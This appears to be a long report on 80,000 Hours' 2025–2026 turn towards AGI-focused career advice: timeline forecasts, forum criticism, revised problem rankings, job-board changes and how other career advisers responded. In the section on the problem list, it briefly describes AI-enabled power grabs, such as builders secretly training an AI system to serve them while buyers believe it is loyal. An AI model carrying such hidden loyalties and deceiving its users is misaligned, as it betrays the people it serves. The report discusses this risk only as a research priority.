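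A commenter on the forum copy of *The case for AGI by 2030* cited a survey in which the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2081. The commenter was also suspicious of company heads, noting that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted something like AGI in two to three years and gave the same estimate 20 months later.

Todd agreed that the executives were probably too optimistic, but his argument relied more on trends than on their word. In the discussion of the announcement, a staff member named Cody had answered a similar point about a 2022 forecasting tournament. He noted that the tournament had about 30 superforecasters and predated much of the recent progress, while the Metaculus forecast drew on over 1,500 people and now stood at 2030. Cody was relying on the same Metaculus question whose definition Bowerman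 had conceded was mediocre.

### How the case held up

Opinion soon shifted against short timelines. In June, 80,000 Hours (2025) sent subscribers a newsletter on the reasons to expect a longer path to AGI, and acknowledged a good chance that it would not arrive by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, opinion reversed in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Rob Wiblin, a host of the organisation's podcast, found the new evidence impressive but less decisive than it first appeared.

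The article's October 2026 revision, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, makes it possible to compare the original argument with what happened.

| Subject | 2025 article | October 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | About 25% solved; somewhere from 50% to nearly all expected by the end of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra had all but exhausted even the hardest tier by September |
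| Task length at 50% success | Just under an hour; six hours to about a day expected by the end of 2026 | Over 16 hours, beyond the range of METR's original scale |
| Agents | Worked "a bit" | Very useful to many software engineers |
| Revenue from leading AI models | Over $10 billion a year | About $100 billion a year |
| Room to make more AI chips | Fivefold, mostly by taking capacity from phones | About twofold before new factories become the limit |

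AI progressed faster in mathematics than Todd had expected. In August 2025 he had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and not 97% until 2030. The original article had also suggested that AI might next answer unsolved scientific questions on its own, and in September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved more than 100 open maths problems. AI companies' revenue had also grown enough that they could pay for a $10 billion training run, which weakened one argument against his view.

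Todd's evidence included a study in which an AI tool reportedly made top materials scientists about 80% more productive. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology later investigated the study, said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

The revision kept the argument about messy work. At 80% reliability, the best models in September 2026 could handle tasks of only about three hours, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that AI still couldn't do most jobs. Some limits had also come closer. Reinforcement learning now used most training computation, so its use of computation could no longer grow much faster than the total. The revision estimated that, from 2029, the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, available computing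 power would grow by roughly 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold growth in recent years.

The revised odds were 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a somewhat later arrival before 2036, and 30% for everything else, assuming no major pause. Each estimate could still move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The revision also used a stricter definition of AGI, requiring AI to do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. The drop from even odds to 40% is therefore weak evidence that the author had become less confident. For someone planning a career, the more useful change was the separate scenario for the early 2030s, which the 2025 article had mentioned only as a hybrid of its two main scenarios.

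### Losing an adviser for every cause

Few critics on the forum denied that AI risk was important. One, Zach, worked on AI full-time and was still disappointed. He thought nobody could be sure enough which cause was most important to justify a central organisation concentrating on just one, especially an organisation that attracted people through a general wish to do good. He cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

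He also argued that AI risk probably comes first only for people who give great weight to future generations. Otherwise, he thought, an extra hour or dollar might do more good for farmed animals or people in poverty. Several commenters replied that no special theory is needed to see a disaster killing everyone now alive as urgent. He accepted that preventing such a disaster was valuable, so this did not fully answer his question of how it compared with the alternatives. Arden, who ran the 80,000 Hours website, thought the risk was high enough to put first without betting everything on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, though putting it first might require some concern for people not yet born.

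Another critic, Rocky, pointed out that short timelines made some of the neglected work more urgent. He said that if transformative AI was five years away, people who had spent their careers on nuclear risk needed to be at their most effective now. Cody agreed, and said such work was within scope wherever it would help the world cope with AI. He thought the loss was smaller than Rocky feared, because the general career guide and the pages on pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming would stay up. But these pages would slowly go out of date, and nobody at 80,000 Hours would look for the next promising career in those fields. The announcement directed readers who wanted new advice to organisations that covered other causes.

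An organiser of a University of Chicago group said it had always encouraged students finishing its introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for career advice, but would now probably stop. He had already felt uneasy about presenting the advice as general when it leaned so heavily towards AI. An 80,000 Hours staff member suggested offering students several advisory services and explaining what 80,000 Hours might overlook. Another commenter thought the change was an improvement because students could now decide for themselves whether they wanted AI-centred advice.

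### A second brand

Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AGI work under a different name and keep at least a small version of the old service, and several others agreed. A new organisation could not quickly reproduce the existing site's 13 years of refinement, trusted name and high place in search results.

Arden replied that the team was considering a second website but leaned towards changing the existing one. It had no plans for a separate organisation, because creating one would take a lot of time and the staff thought the matter urgent. She also thought it would be wrong for a site that claimed to tell people what they needed to know for a high-impact career to give short timelines little prominence.

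Another commenter argued that effective altruism needs at least one adviser covering all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Someone else replied that the movement also needs a first-rate adviser on AI careers immediately, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could become one fast enough. If both are right, the choice depends on which gap would do more harm over the next one to three years, and which one another organisation could more easily fill. The site's reputation supports both arguments, since it would help a new AI service as much as it had helped the old one. Nobody in the discussion estimated how long another organisation would take to fill either gap.

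Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, worried most about the name and the homepage. He said that he would probably have skipped a site about AI careers, and that he had come to care about AI only after a general site introduced him to effective altruism. 80,000 Hours replied that it planned to keep presenting itself as a service for impactful careers in general, and would test different ways of describing its new focus.

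### Reputation and recruitment

A commenter named Håkon asked what would happen if AI levelled off at an impressive but unremarkable stage. Ten years of advice across many causes had earned 80,000 Hours a lot of trust, and a wrong bet on AGI could damage that trust for years. Arden accepted the risk and wrote that slow AI progress would probably be worse for the organisation but better for the world. She added that staff would tell people that plans relying on short timelines might not work out. Someone else asked why people discussed only the harm of being wrong, when an organisation that correctly identified the most important problem early would gain credibility.

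Håkon also worried that fewer newcomers would join effective altruism, since people often start with global health or animal welfare and consider AI later. Bowerman told another critic, Nick Laing, that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve pressing problems, not to bring people into the movement. Laing answered that it still brought in a great many people, and that the announcement should have listed losing them as one of the main downsides. Chana, a recently hired staff member, thought the change was worth it but called it "definitely a hit" to recruitment.

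Arden agreed that the audience might shrink, but she hoped urgency would attract other people, including older people whom the previous messages had not reached. She also thought 80,000 Hours could do more good overall even with a smaller audience, because some careers do far more good than others. No one offered data on whether the new readers would outnumber those who left.

Geoffrey Miller criticized the new focus from the opposite direction, arguing that there was no credible safe path to AGI in the time available, so talk of "helping the transition to AGI go well" gave people false comfort. He accused 80,000 Hours of having already done harm by sending young effective altruists to AI companies, which in his view used them to look responsible while racing ahead. Arden said that the new focus included working out how to pause AI development. She was more hopeful than Miller about making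 AGI safe, but more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop.

### Consultation and warning

In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a newcomer writing as BiologyTranslated objected mainly that 80,000 Hours had, as far as the writer knew, neither consulted the movement publicly nor warned it. Introductory courses had the site's pages on their reading lists, and their organisers could not tell whether the links would last. BiologyTranslated had moved from clinical medicine towards preventing pandemics partly because of the site's list of problems and its career coaching, and doubted that someone arriving now would have the same chance.

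A commenter replied that effective altruist institutions had favoured AI for years, and that saying so openly made it much easier for young people to form their own view. The author found this partly persuasive. Another commenter doubted that earlier notice would have done much more than soften the shock, and thought an independent organisation should do what it considers best without asking the movement to vote. BiologyTranslated answered that a few months' warning would have given other advisers time to prepare for more students. This seems the strongest argument for earlier notice, which would not have required 80,000 Hours to let anyone else decide.

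Staff defended the decision more firmly than the announcement. Chana said the organisation had been discussing the change for more than a year, which reassured her that it was not rushing. Cody said one purpose of publishing the strategy was to let other organisations coordinate around it, though they could do so only after it had taken effect. When Laing called the announcement tone-deaf towards people working on other causes, Bowerman apologised for the hurt it had caused, and Arden said she wished she had helped it show more of the thought behind the trade-offs.

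### A commitment to turn back

One commenter accepted the change but argued that if short timelines had caused it, 80,000 Hours should commit in advance to reversing it should those timelines prove wrong. The commenter suggested that the organisation leave its "emergency AGI response mode" and return to a broader focus if yearly investment in AI fell below some number of billions of dollars, or if models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. The commenter left the figures blank and asked 80,000 Hours to make them specific and publish them. This would reassure people working on other causes that AI could not dominate the movement permanently.

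80,000 Hours had made a looser commitment than the one the commenter proposed. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, which might include new information about the course of AI or about how much good the strategy was doing, so that it could react quickly. It did not say what the signs would be, when it would choose them or whether it would publish them. A warning sign would lead only to a review, and the new focus was now the default, with a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. Under the commenter's plan, a missed threshold would trigger the return itself, and outsiders could see whether it had happened.

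The looser promise does cover one possibility that the commenter's thresholds don't, which is that AI advances as fast as expected but 80,000 Hours turns out to be bad at helping people work on it. That failure wouldn't show up in investment or benchmark scores.

Good thresholds would also have been hard to choose. Someone who picked FrontierMath in March 2025 as a test for 2030 would have seen AI pass it by September 2026, when AI still couldn't do most jobs. An investment threshold would be less likely to be passed too early, but a recession or a war over Taiwan could cut investment without showing that AGI was decades away. Based on Todd's own argument, more informative measures would have included whether time horizons at high reliability keep lengthening and whether AI revenue keeps growing as computing power becomes harder to expand. He expected the answer between about 2028 and 2032,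 so committing to review the strategy publicly in those years would have fitted his case better than a single test in 2030.

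## 2025 and 2026: which problems and jobs 80,000 Hours now recommends

Five months before it shifted its focus to AGI, 80,000 Hours reordered its list of problems, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI timelines. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) raised factory farming into the top group and moved climate change down beside global health. The main reason was neglectedness. Annual spending on climate change had nearly doubled since 2019/20 to about $1.27 trillion, more than 3,000 times what the world spent on reducing factory farming. Another reason was that recent projections made warming above 4°C look less likely.

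In the same update, 80,000 Hours created a group of "emerging challenges", problems that might prove extremely pressing but that few people had studied. One was the moral status of digital minds, or whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect. Only dozens of people worked on it full-time. 80,000 Hours thought AI safety had been in a similar position about ten years earlier, when its pioneers had unusual influence partly because nobody else was doing the work. So the organization was already recommending work on the welfare of AI systems before it changed its strategy.

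The update's one argument about timing concerned climate change. Johannes Ackva, a grantmaker, had told 80,000 Hours that policy and technology might largely settle the path of emissions within 10 to 15 years. People tend to do their best work after at least a decade in a field, so a young person entering climate work might become useful too late. On AI, 80,000 Hours drew the opposite conclusion from a short window and urged people to hurry. Both conclusions can be right, but only if newcomers to AI become useful much faster than Ackva expected of newcomers to climate work.

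### How the list of problems changed

80,000 Hours made the larger revision three months after its change of strategy, in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Until then, its main article on AI risk had dealt mostly with AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human interests. It then added a separate problem near the top of the list, AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a country or more. For example, the people who build an AI system might secretly train it to serve them, then sell it to governments, businesses and armies that believe it is loyal to its users.

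80,000 Hours admitted that it didn't know how likely or severe such power grabs would be, but said so few people worked on them that an extra person might do more good there than on preventing a takeover by AI itself. It added that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it. 80,000 Hours was covering more dangers from AI in general because AGI might arrive by 2030, but it ranked this one so high because it was neglected.

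The table compares the October 2024 list with the versions of March and November 2026.

| Problem | October 2024 | 2026 | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Top problem | First; renamed "loss of control" by November | Scale and neglectedness; a top problem since 2016 |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | Partly covered by "stable totalitarianism", an emerging challenge | Second | Wider definition of AI work, neglectedness, short timelines |
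| Engineered pandemics | Top problem | Third | A top problem since 2016; AI may now make biological weapons easier to build |
| Welfare of AI systems | New emerging challenge | Emerging priority | Neglectedness |
| Nuclear war | Separate problem | Part of great power conflict | Simpler presentation |
| Factory farming | Newly among the top problems | Below AI, pandemics and great power conflict | Scale and neglectedness for the 2024 rise |
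| Global health | "Other pressing problems" | Just above climate change, the last on the main list | Less neglected than factory farming, and fewer individuals affected |
| Building effective altruism, global priorities research, institutional decision-making | On the list | Removed in June 2025 | Clarity: these are ways of working on other problems |

80,000 Hours no longer lists nuclear war separately because it regards nuclear war as a major part of the worst wars between great powers, but it still recommends careers in nuclear security. It also still lists pandemics, and now has a second reason to do so. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) described its focus as existential-scale issues stemming from advanced AI, and gave AI-enabled biological risks as an example alongside misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power. Preventing pandemics can therefore count as working on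 AI, or at least on a danger that AI makes worse.

80,000 Hours' list of emerging priorities also moved towards AI. It included invertebrate welfare in 2024, but by November 2026 that was not among the six priorities listed. The six included gradual disempowerment, where competition pushes people to hand control to AI bit by bit, and using AI to improve human decisions, which resembles the "institutional decision-making" entry that the organisation had removed.

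A change in the expected date of AGI seems to have had little effect on the order of the list. In January, Small Wars Journal (2026) reposted the list with an introduction warning that AGI might arrive "as soon as 2030". By March, 80,000 Hours had changed this to "within the next decade", although 2030 still appeared further down the page. It may have softened the wording only to keep the page from going out of date. The May strategy described very capable AI as likely by 2040, and a footnote explained that this was deliberately conservative so that the document would not need constant updating.

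In its notes to the March list, 80,000 Hours also described what would change its ranking. It said readers should move factory farming and global health up if they doubted that AGI was near, gave no special weight to catastrophes or future generations, and wanted more certainty that their work would help. If they also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. But readers who cared only about people alive today and thought AGI might arrive by 2030 would plausibly still put AI and biological risks first. Timelines matter more to these readers because a disaster in 2080 would kill few people now alive.

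80,000 Hours favours problems that few people work on, which keeps moving its list towards newer AI problems. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its 2026 career guide, estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, and only tens on many of the other risks from AI. As more people take up alignment research, the reasoning that once favoured it will favour AI problems that fewer people work on.

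The lower half of the list is based mainly on research done before the change of strategy. 80,000 Hours still tends to think that people can often do more good by working on factory farming than on global health. But if a new vaccine or a cut in foreign aid changed the case for global health work, the ranking might not reflect it.

### AI careers and other careers

The list of careers changed more than the list of problems. 80,000 Hours listed 11 priority paths from December 2023 until at least August 2024, according to the prediction-market question *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*. By April 2026, the site's menu listed six AI-focused paths and nine "other top paths". By November, it listed nine AI-focused paths and eight others.

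| Career | December 2023 to August 2024 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, AI safety research, AI hardware, China and AI | Priority paths | AI-focused | AI-focused |
| Information security | Priority path, for all "high-impact areas" | AI-focused | AI-focused, renamed "AI security" |
| Building the AI safety field | Not on the list | AI-focused | AI-focused |
| Grantmaking | Priority path, for all pressing problems | Not in the menu | AI-focused, for AI safety only |
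| Deciding which problems matter most | Priority path, "global priorities" | Other top path | AI-focused, as "macrostrategy" |
| AI safety advocacy | Not on the list | Not in the menu | AI-focused |
| Biosecurity, nuclear security, operations, building effective altruism | Priority paths | Other top paths | Other top paths |
| Journalism, founding organisations, earning to give, US electoral politics | Not on the list | Other top paths | Other top paths |

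The original six AI-focused paths cover different kinds of work. People in AI policy try to shape laws and company rules, and technical researchers try to make AI systems safe. Fieldbuilders recruit and support others. Security specialists protect AI systems and their developers from theft and sabotage, and hardware experts advise on the chips that make large AI systems possible. The China path is for people who can work on AI safety in China or on how other countries deal with China.

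The menu doesn't include reasons for the changes, but the new names suggest a wider definition of AI work more than a new forecast. Two of the three paths added by November closely resemble careers that 80,000 Hours had once recommended for all its problems, and only advocacy looks new. The 2026 menu recommends grantmaking in AI safety, for example, whereas a grantmaker in 2024 could have funded work on any pressing problem. The other paths remain important, since operations staff and founders can work on AI too.

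The 2026 menu lists only some of 80,000 Hours' career pages, so a path missing in 2024 was not necessarily new to the site. *Top-recommended careers*, an archive page from August 2025, already included founding new projects, as well as forecasting research, which was in neither 2026 menu.

### Moving into AI safety with the skills one has

Many of these careers need skills that people already use elsewhere. A 2026 80,000 Hours newsletter article, written for people who assume they have nothing to offer, argued that helping AI go well is a goal and not a skill set. Its author had worked as a writer and editor, mostly on religion and medieval history, before using the same skills to write about AI.

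The author advises readers to look first for the "AI safety version" of their current job. People in marketing or journalism can explain AI risk to the public, because insiders have mostly written about it for other insiders. Those who have run offices or events can make sure an organisation hires the right staff at the right time and everyone has health insurance. Former officials can move into AI policy even if they never worked on AI, and people who are good at building communities can help build the AI safety community. They all still need to learn roughly how AI systems work and fail, and who is doing what about it, but the author thinks they can do so without starting their careers again.

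Others may find that their skills fit a job that sounds quite different. When the author's manager moved from tech support into his first AI-related job, one of his colleagues was a former critical care nurse. Nurses and operations managers both need to be well organised and good at solving problems. This resembles Karnofsky's earlier advice on aptitudes.

The article is less encouraging to early-career academics, who probably can't move into AI safety without hurting their chances of an academic job. If they leave academia anyway, their research and writing skills may transfer well to technical safety work or policy. Tenured academics have more freedom and can write about AI from within their own subject, where their position may give the work extra influence.

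The choice depends more on AI timelines for a young academic than for an events manager, because the manager can probably go back to ordinary events work if AI progress slows, while an academic who leaves may not be able to return to academia.

The author also warns against staying in a field only because of the time already spent on it, and thinks people under 30 in particular may do best to start from scratch. High-school students have said they wanted to use their biology skills because they had done well in an international olympiad, which the author considers a poor reason to choose a career in biology. 80,000 Hours says older people can often contribute to its chosen problems sooner than younger ones, though younger people are more willing to change careers.

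Job advertisements support some of this advice. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by Weronika Zurek, a fellow on a programme for people building the AI safety field, covers the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common skill, tagged in 43% of postings. Policy was tagged in 24%, software engineering in 21%, operations and information security in 19% each, management in 14%, and outreach, which includes communications, in 7%. A posting could be tagged with several skills. The true figure for operations may be nearer 15%, because the job board's staff counted strategy under operations until mid-2024.

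By contrast, 52% of the 349 leadership jobs called for management and only 9% for research. At AI companies, information security was the most common skill, at 49%. Outreach reached 21% at non-governmental organisations. Zurek concluded that programmes preparing people for AI safety work focus too much on researchers.

These figures are good evidence for widening the advice to operations, policy and security, but weaker evidence for widening it to communications. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* also found that outreach jobs were the least common, though the organisation expected more of them later. Neither analysis counted applicants. If hundreds of capable people apply for each operations job and only a few for each security job, an extra operations manager may add little even though operations jobs are common. Zurek also noted that some employers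 fill jobs without advertising them, and that she relied on 80,000 Hours' judgement of which jobs were worth including.

### The job board narrows

The job board matters because employers hire from it. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations for its *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, and learned of about 181 new placements that it attributed to the board. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, about a fifth of top candidates had come from the board.

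The number of AI jobs posted on the board was already growing before the change of strategy. 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. If Zurek counted the same kinds of job, her total implies roughly 125 a month from January 2025 to early March 2026. Figures from Conor Barnes of the job board team add up to 287 biosecurity jobs in 2025, or about 24 a month. 80,000 Hours warns users that the number of jobs listed for a problem doesn't indicate how important it thinks the problem is.

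In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped accepting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, the clearest case of the organisation narrowing its recommendations because of timelines. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager wrote that recent models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos, had improved faster than expected. The manager now thought transformative AI was quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040, and that with so little time to prepare, it was relatively unlikely to go well by default. The manager also considered a plateau in AI progress very unlikely.

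These dates alone don't justify the decision, since Cotra's median was already 2040 in 2022, when 80,000 Hours still advised on many causes. The case for the decision depends more on the chance that transformative AI arrives much earlier, and on the belief that extra people can still improve the outcome. The manager was also more confident than the organisation's October 2026 article, which gave a 30% chance that transformative AI would not arrive before 2036. Some of that 30% covers slow progress without a plateau, but 30% is a large chance to set aside when recommending jobs to mid-career people.

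Entry-level and junior jobs in the three areas stayed, mainly because they build career capital. The manager thought that effective altruist charities in global health and animal welfare teach careful estimation and habits of mind that beginners would struggle to learn elsewhere and could later bring to AI. Another reason was that 80,000 Hours had found relatively few entry-level AI openings. But if transformative AI arrives in five years, someone who spends three of them at a malaria charity has only two left to use that training on AI. Keeping these jobs makes most sense if transformative AI arrives somewhat later, or if people learn the skills quickly.

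Biosecurity, nuclear security, macrostrategy and building effective altruism were unaffected, as were animal welfare jobs that deal with AI. 80,000 Hours argued that powerful AI could help people build weapons and could upset the balance between nuclear powers. It also thought biosecurity was worthwhile even without AI, and that the movement should keep asking where people can do the most good, in case the current answer is wrong.

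The manager answered the objection that some people are better suited to other causes by saying that fit for a type of job usually doesn't depend on the cause. That is plausible for an operations manager or a press officer, but much less so for an epidemiologist who has spent 15 years on malaria, and the change applies only to jobs for people with experience. 80,000 Hours itself says in its notes on the problem list that a person may well have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits better, enough to justify working on a less pressing problem.

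Another worry was that the board would lose users. 80,000 Hours reported that since the 2025 change, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two. This suggests few would leave. But the team had already been putting less effort into finding jobs in the three areas, so the clicks partly reflect which jobs were listed. The manager said a drop in users would not have changed the decision.

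The board's older guidance was to treat a job's absence as neutral, since the staff might never have seen it. For an experienced person looking for work in global health, the absence now reflects a policy. The board's manager accepted that this policy could be mistaken and added more prominent links to other job boards, including those of Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. After the complaints about lack of warning in 2025, 80,000 Hours worked with these groups so that they could keep supporting the employers it was dropping.

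## 2025 and 2026: what other career organisations and funders did

The other organisations that advise effective altruists are much smaller than 80,000 Hours, which reached 50 staff in early 2026. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers or give more, ran all its 2025 programmes with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time employees and a network of volunteers. Some of these organisations shifted their focus to AI before 80,000 Hours did. Others kept covering a wide range of causes and published plans that don't mention AI timelines. Several depend on funding from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

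### Advisers who turned to AI early

Successif, which advises people in mid-career, announced an AI programme in autumn 2023, about a year and a half before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. It reserved most of its one-to-one advice for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It still offered everyone else peer groups and group coaching, or might refer them to one of the growing number of other services for mid-career people.

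Timelines were part of Successif's reasoning, though it gave no dates. It wrote that "shortened timelines" made it essential to recruit professionals who could do the job without years of study and could also manage and mentor the younger people already in the field. Lawsen, thinking mostly of newcomers, had argued that a ten-year timeline still left room for long training. Successif instead looked for people who were already trained. An experienced manager who needs three months to learn about AI runs little risk of AGI arriving before they are ready.

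Successif's advisers had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 people by mid-2025, and *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* describes what they learned. They often saw people spend too long on courses, which felt safer than applying for jobs and meeting people in the field. The advisers preferred small projects with visible results, such as replicating a research paper or freelancing. One person volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised the work, and was eventually invited to join the advisory board of a group working on AI risk. A school principal was offered a job managing research at an AI governance think tank. Successif chose these examples and didn't report in the article how many of the people it advised found jobs.

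The article also warns that hundreds of people, and sometimes more than a thousand, apply for a single job in the field. Zurek's count of job advertisements couldn't measure this competition.

BlueDot Impact trains people for the same field. According to its *About us* page, it grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021, taught its first AI safety course to 400 people in 2022 and had trained more than 10,000 by November 2026. It also teaches AI governance and biosecurity. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, which a student can fit into one intensive week, whereas a doctorate can take six years. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to enter the field.

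BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates find impactful jobs within six months of a course. If that held for all 10,000 people, 2,500 of them would have found such jobs. A year or so earlier, BlueDot estimated that only roughly 2,000 people worked on AI safety full-time. The 25% may cover only people who finish, or only recent courses, or it may include jobs outside AI safety. It also doesn't show how many graduates would have found such jobs without the course.

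The estimate of 2,000 comes from BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio*, an undated post apparently from late 2025. BlueDot says the field needs 100,000 people by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes, but doesn't explain how it reached that number. The post gives no AGI forecast, though the 2030 deadline suggests a short timeline. To grow from 2,000 to 100,000 in five years, the field would have to more than double every year. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts its growth between 2017 and 2025 at 3,000%, or a little over 50% a year.

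Training alone could not produce that growth, since employers already have far more applicants than jobs. BlueDot seems to recognise this, because it now looks for founders as well as employees. In its "startup studio", staff study a problem and then try to recruit an experienced founder to solve it. They prefer them to junior people because they think past success is the best predictor of future success. Like Successif, BlueDot is looking for people who need little preparation.

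### Advisers who kept their range

Probably Good advises people across many causes. In late 2024, Coefficient Giving gave it a large grant to expand. This was some months before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy, so Probably Good's growth did not begin as a response to that change. Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) reports that the organisation then rebuilt its advice service almost from scratch, hired two advisers and held more than 500 calls. Its job board now gets over 150,000 clicks a year. Probably Good paused headhunting and workshops so its advisers could concentrate on calls.

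When a commenter asked how Probably Good differed from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good answered that it covered more causes, helped a broader range of people and offered a broader range of services. Neither the announcement nor the discussion below it contains a view on AI timelines. Probably Good does cover AI, though. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes calls with Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. The advisers confirmed that AI safety organisations needed the writer's skills, a need the writer rarely saw on job boards, and encouraged the writer to keep volunteering and take a course.

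High Impact Professionals also kept its range. Its summary of 2025 doesn't discuss AI timelines, and for 2026 it planned to enrol more people and keep in better touch with past participants. It revised its earlier results downwards by removing a few career changes that hadn't happened in the end.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, committed more explicitly to breadth. About a week after 80,000 Hours announced its change, the Centre published *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026. The Centre promised a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting the movement's way of thinking ahead of any one cause.

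*Building sustainable momentum*, published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that participation in the Centre's programmes grew by 20–25% at every level of involvement during 2025. The Centre's targets had been 7.5–10%, and participation had fallen in the previous two years. Critics of 80,000 Hours had feared that its new focus would bring fewer newcomers into effective altruism. These figures show no such fall in the first year, but participation might have grown faster if 80,000 Hours hadn't changed its focus. People who discover effective altruism through a career guide may also take years to reach a conference or a local group.

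William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thought the movement should change more than this. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), he strongly agreed with putting principles first but thought the phrase could be used as an excuse for promoting the classic mix of causes. He wanted the movement to make the transition to a world with AGI a major focus, though far from the only one, and to take up problems beyond what people usually mean by AI safety.

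The organisations publish different measures of their results.

| Organisation | Period | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Good | About 18 months to May 2026 | 85+ moves into impactful careers; 190+ changes of career plan |
| High Impact Professionals | 2025 | 50+ career changes; about 70 pledges to donate |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | 2024 | 26 moves into animal advocacy |
| Successif | To mid-2025 | 400+ sessions with 200+ people |
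| BlueDot Impact | 2022 to November 2026 | 10,000+ people trained |
| 80,000 Hours' job board | Second half of 2025 | About 181 placements |

Probably Good, High Impact Professionals and Animal Advocacy Careers together report career changes at a rate of about 130 a year. 80,000 Hours credits its job board alone with more than that in six months. The comparison is rough because each organisation decides what counts and how much credit to take. Probably Good asks people how likely they would have been to change careers without its help, and calls this method "very much a work in progress". Its reported 17-fold growth started from only about five career changes in the previous period.

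### The space 80,000 Hours left

80,000 Hours suggested in March 2025 that someone might start an organisation to give career advice on biosecurity, nuclear security or both, excluding the areas where they overlap with AI. By late 2026 several groups offered parts of such a service in biosecurity. Probably Good had already made biosecurity a temporary focus of its advice, which it announced in *Interested in biosecurity* in November 2024. BlueDot also runs a biosecurity course, but describes its subject as defence against biological threats that AI makes possible, which is the part 80,000 Hours had said it would keep covering.

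In June 2026, sharmaayushmaan (2026), a member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's groups team, offered in *Launch a biosecurity group on your campus* to mentor people starting biosecurity groups at top universities. This was a personal offer, not a service of the Centre. The Centre has also tested a scheme that matched newcomers with people working in biosecurity. The Centre's undated announcement of the scheme, *Get advice from a biosecurity professional*, recommends 80,000 Hours for advice on other subjects, so it may well predate the change of strategy.

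None of these groups announced anything similar for nuclear security. 80,000 Hours still has a page recommending nuclear careers, but a student may struggle to find an adviser who knows which jobs have opened or closed since 2025.

In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra suggested that a number of generalists (people good at operations, writing or non-technical research) should probably move from AI to biosecurity. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, which makes the AI risk roughly 7 to 30 times larger. Switching therefore makes sense only if the share of biological risk an extra person could remove is at least that many times larger than the share of AI risk they could remove. Cotra thought this plausible because far fewer people work on biosecurity and much of the work is straightforward, whereas straightforward work is harder to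 find in AI, especially outside technical research.

BlueDot's study of protective equipment is a good example of what she meant. BlueDot proposed stockpiling reusable respirators so that people who deliver food, water and power could keep working through a severe pandemic. It estimated that a North American stockpile might cost $1–20 billion, and knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time. A manager who knows how to buy and store equipment on a large scale would have a fairly clear next step.

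Nobody has clearly replaced 80,000 Hours' research into careers outside AI. Probably Good has rewritten its main articles, and other groups offer coaching, courses and introductions. These services depend on research into which problems and jobs deserve more people, but the Coefficient Giving fund that supports general career organisations has chosen not to prioritise research comparing causes. The fund said that the value of such research is hard to judge and the standard it must meet is very high, though it might return to the subject later.

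### Animal welfare and global health

Animal Advocacy Careers, the main adviser for people who want to work on animal welfare, has expanded into policy. Its stated reasons had nothing to do with AI timelines. It said that charities have too few high-impact jobs for all the talented people who want one, and that the most valuable of these jobs, such as leading a charity or raising money, don't suit everyone. It launched its first policy fellowship and planned to at least double its coaching in 2025, though it later clarified that it knew of only eight career changes that had come from advising in 2024.

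Individual animal advocates have said much more about AI. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* cites forecasts whose dates for a 25% chance of AGI often fall between 2026 and 2032, and treats that as enough to affect plans for animals. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* assumes AGI will arrive within five to ten years but says it's hard to know how advocates should respond.

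The strongest call for change concerns campaigns against cages for hens. Campaigners first won promises from the companies that were easiest to persuade, then used those wins to press larger ones. Almost ten years later, many companies promised to change, and campaigners used the promises to argue for state laws that would enforce them. *Input needed* admires this strategy but calls it "not viable in 2026" because it took many years to help living animals. It also asks how pressure on companies would work if AI replaced their staff and changed what consumers wanted.

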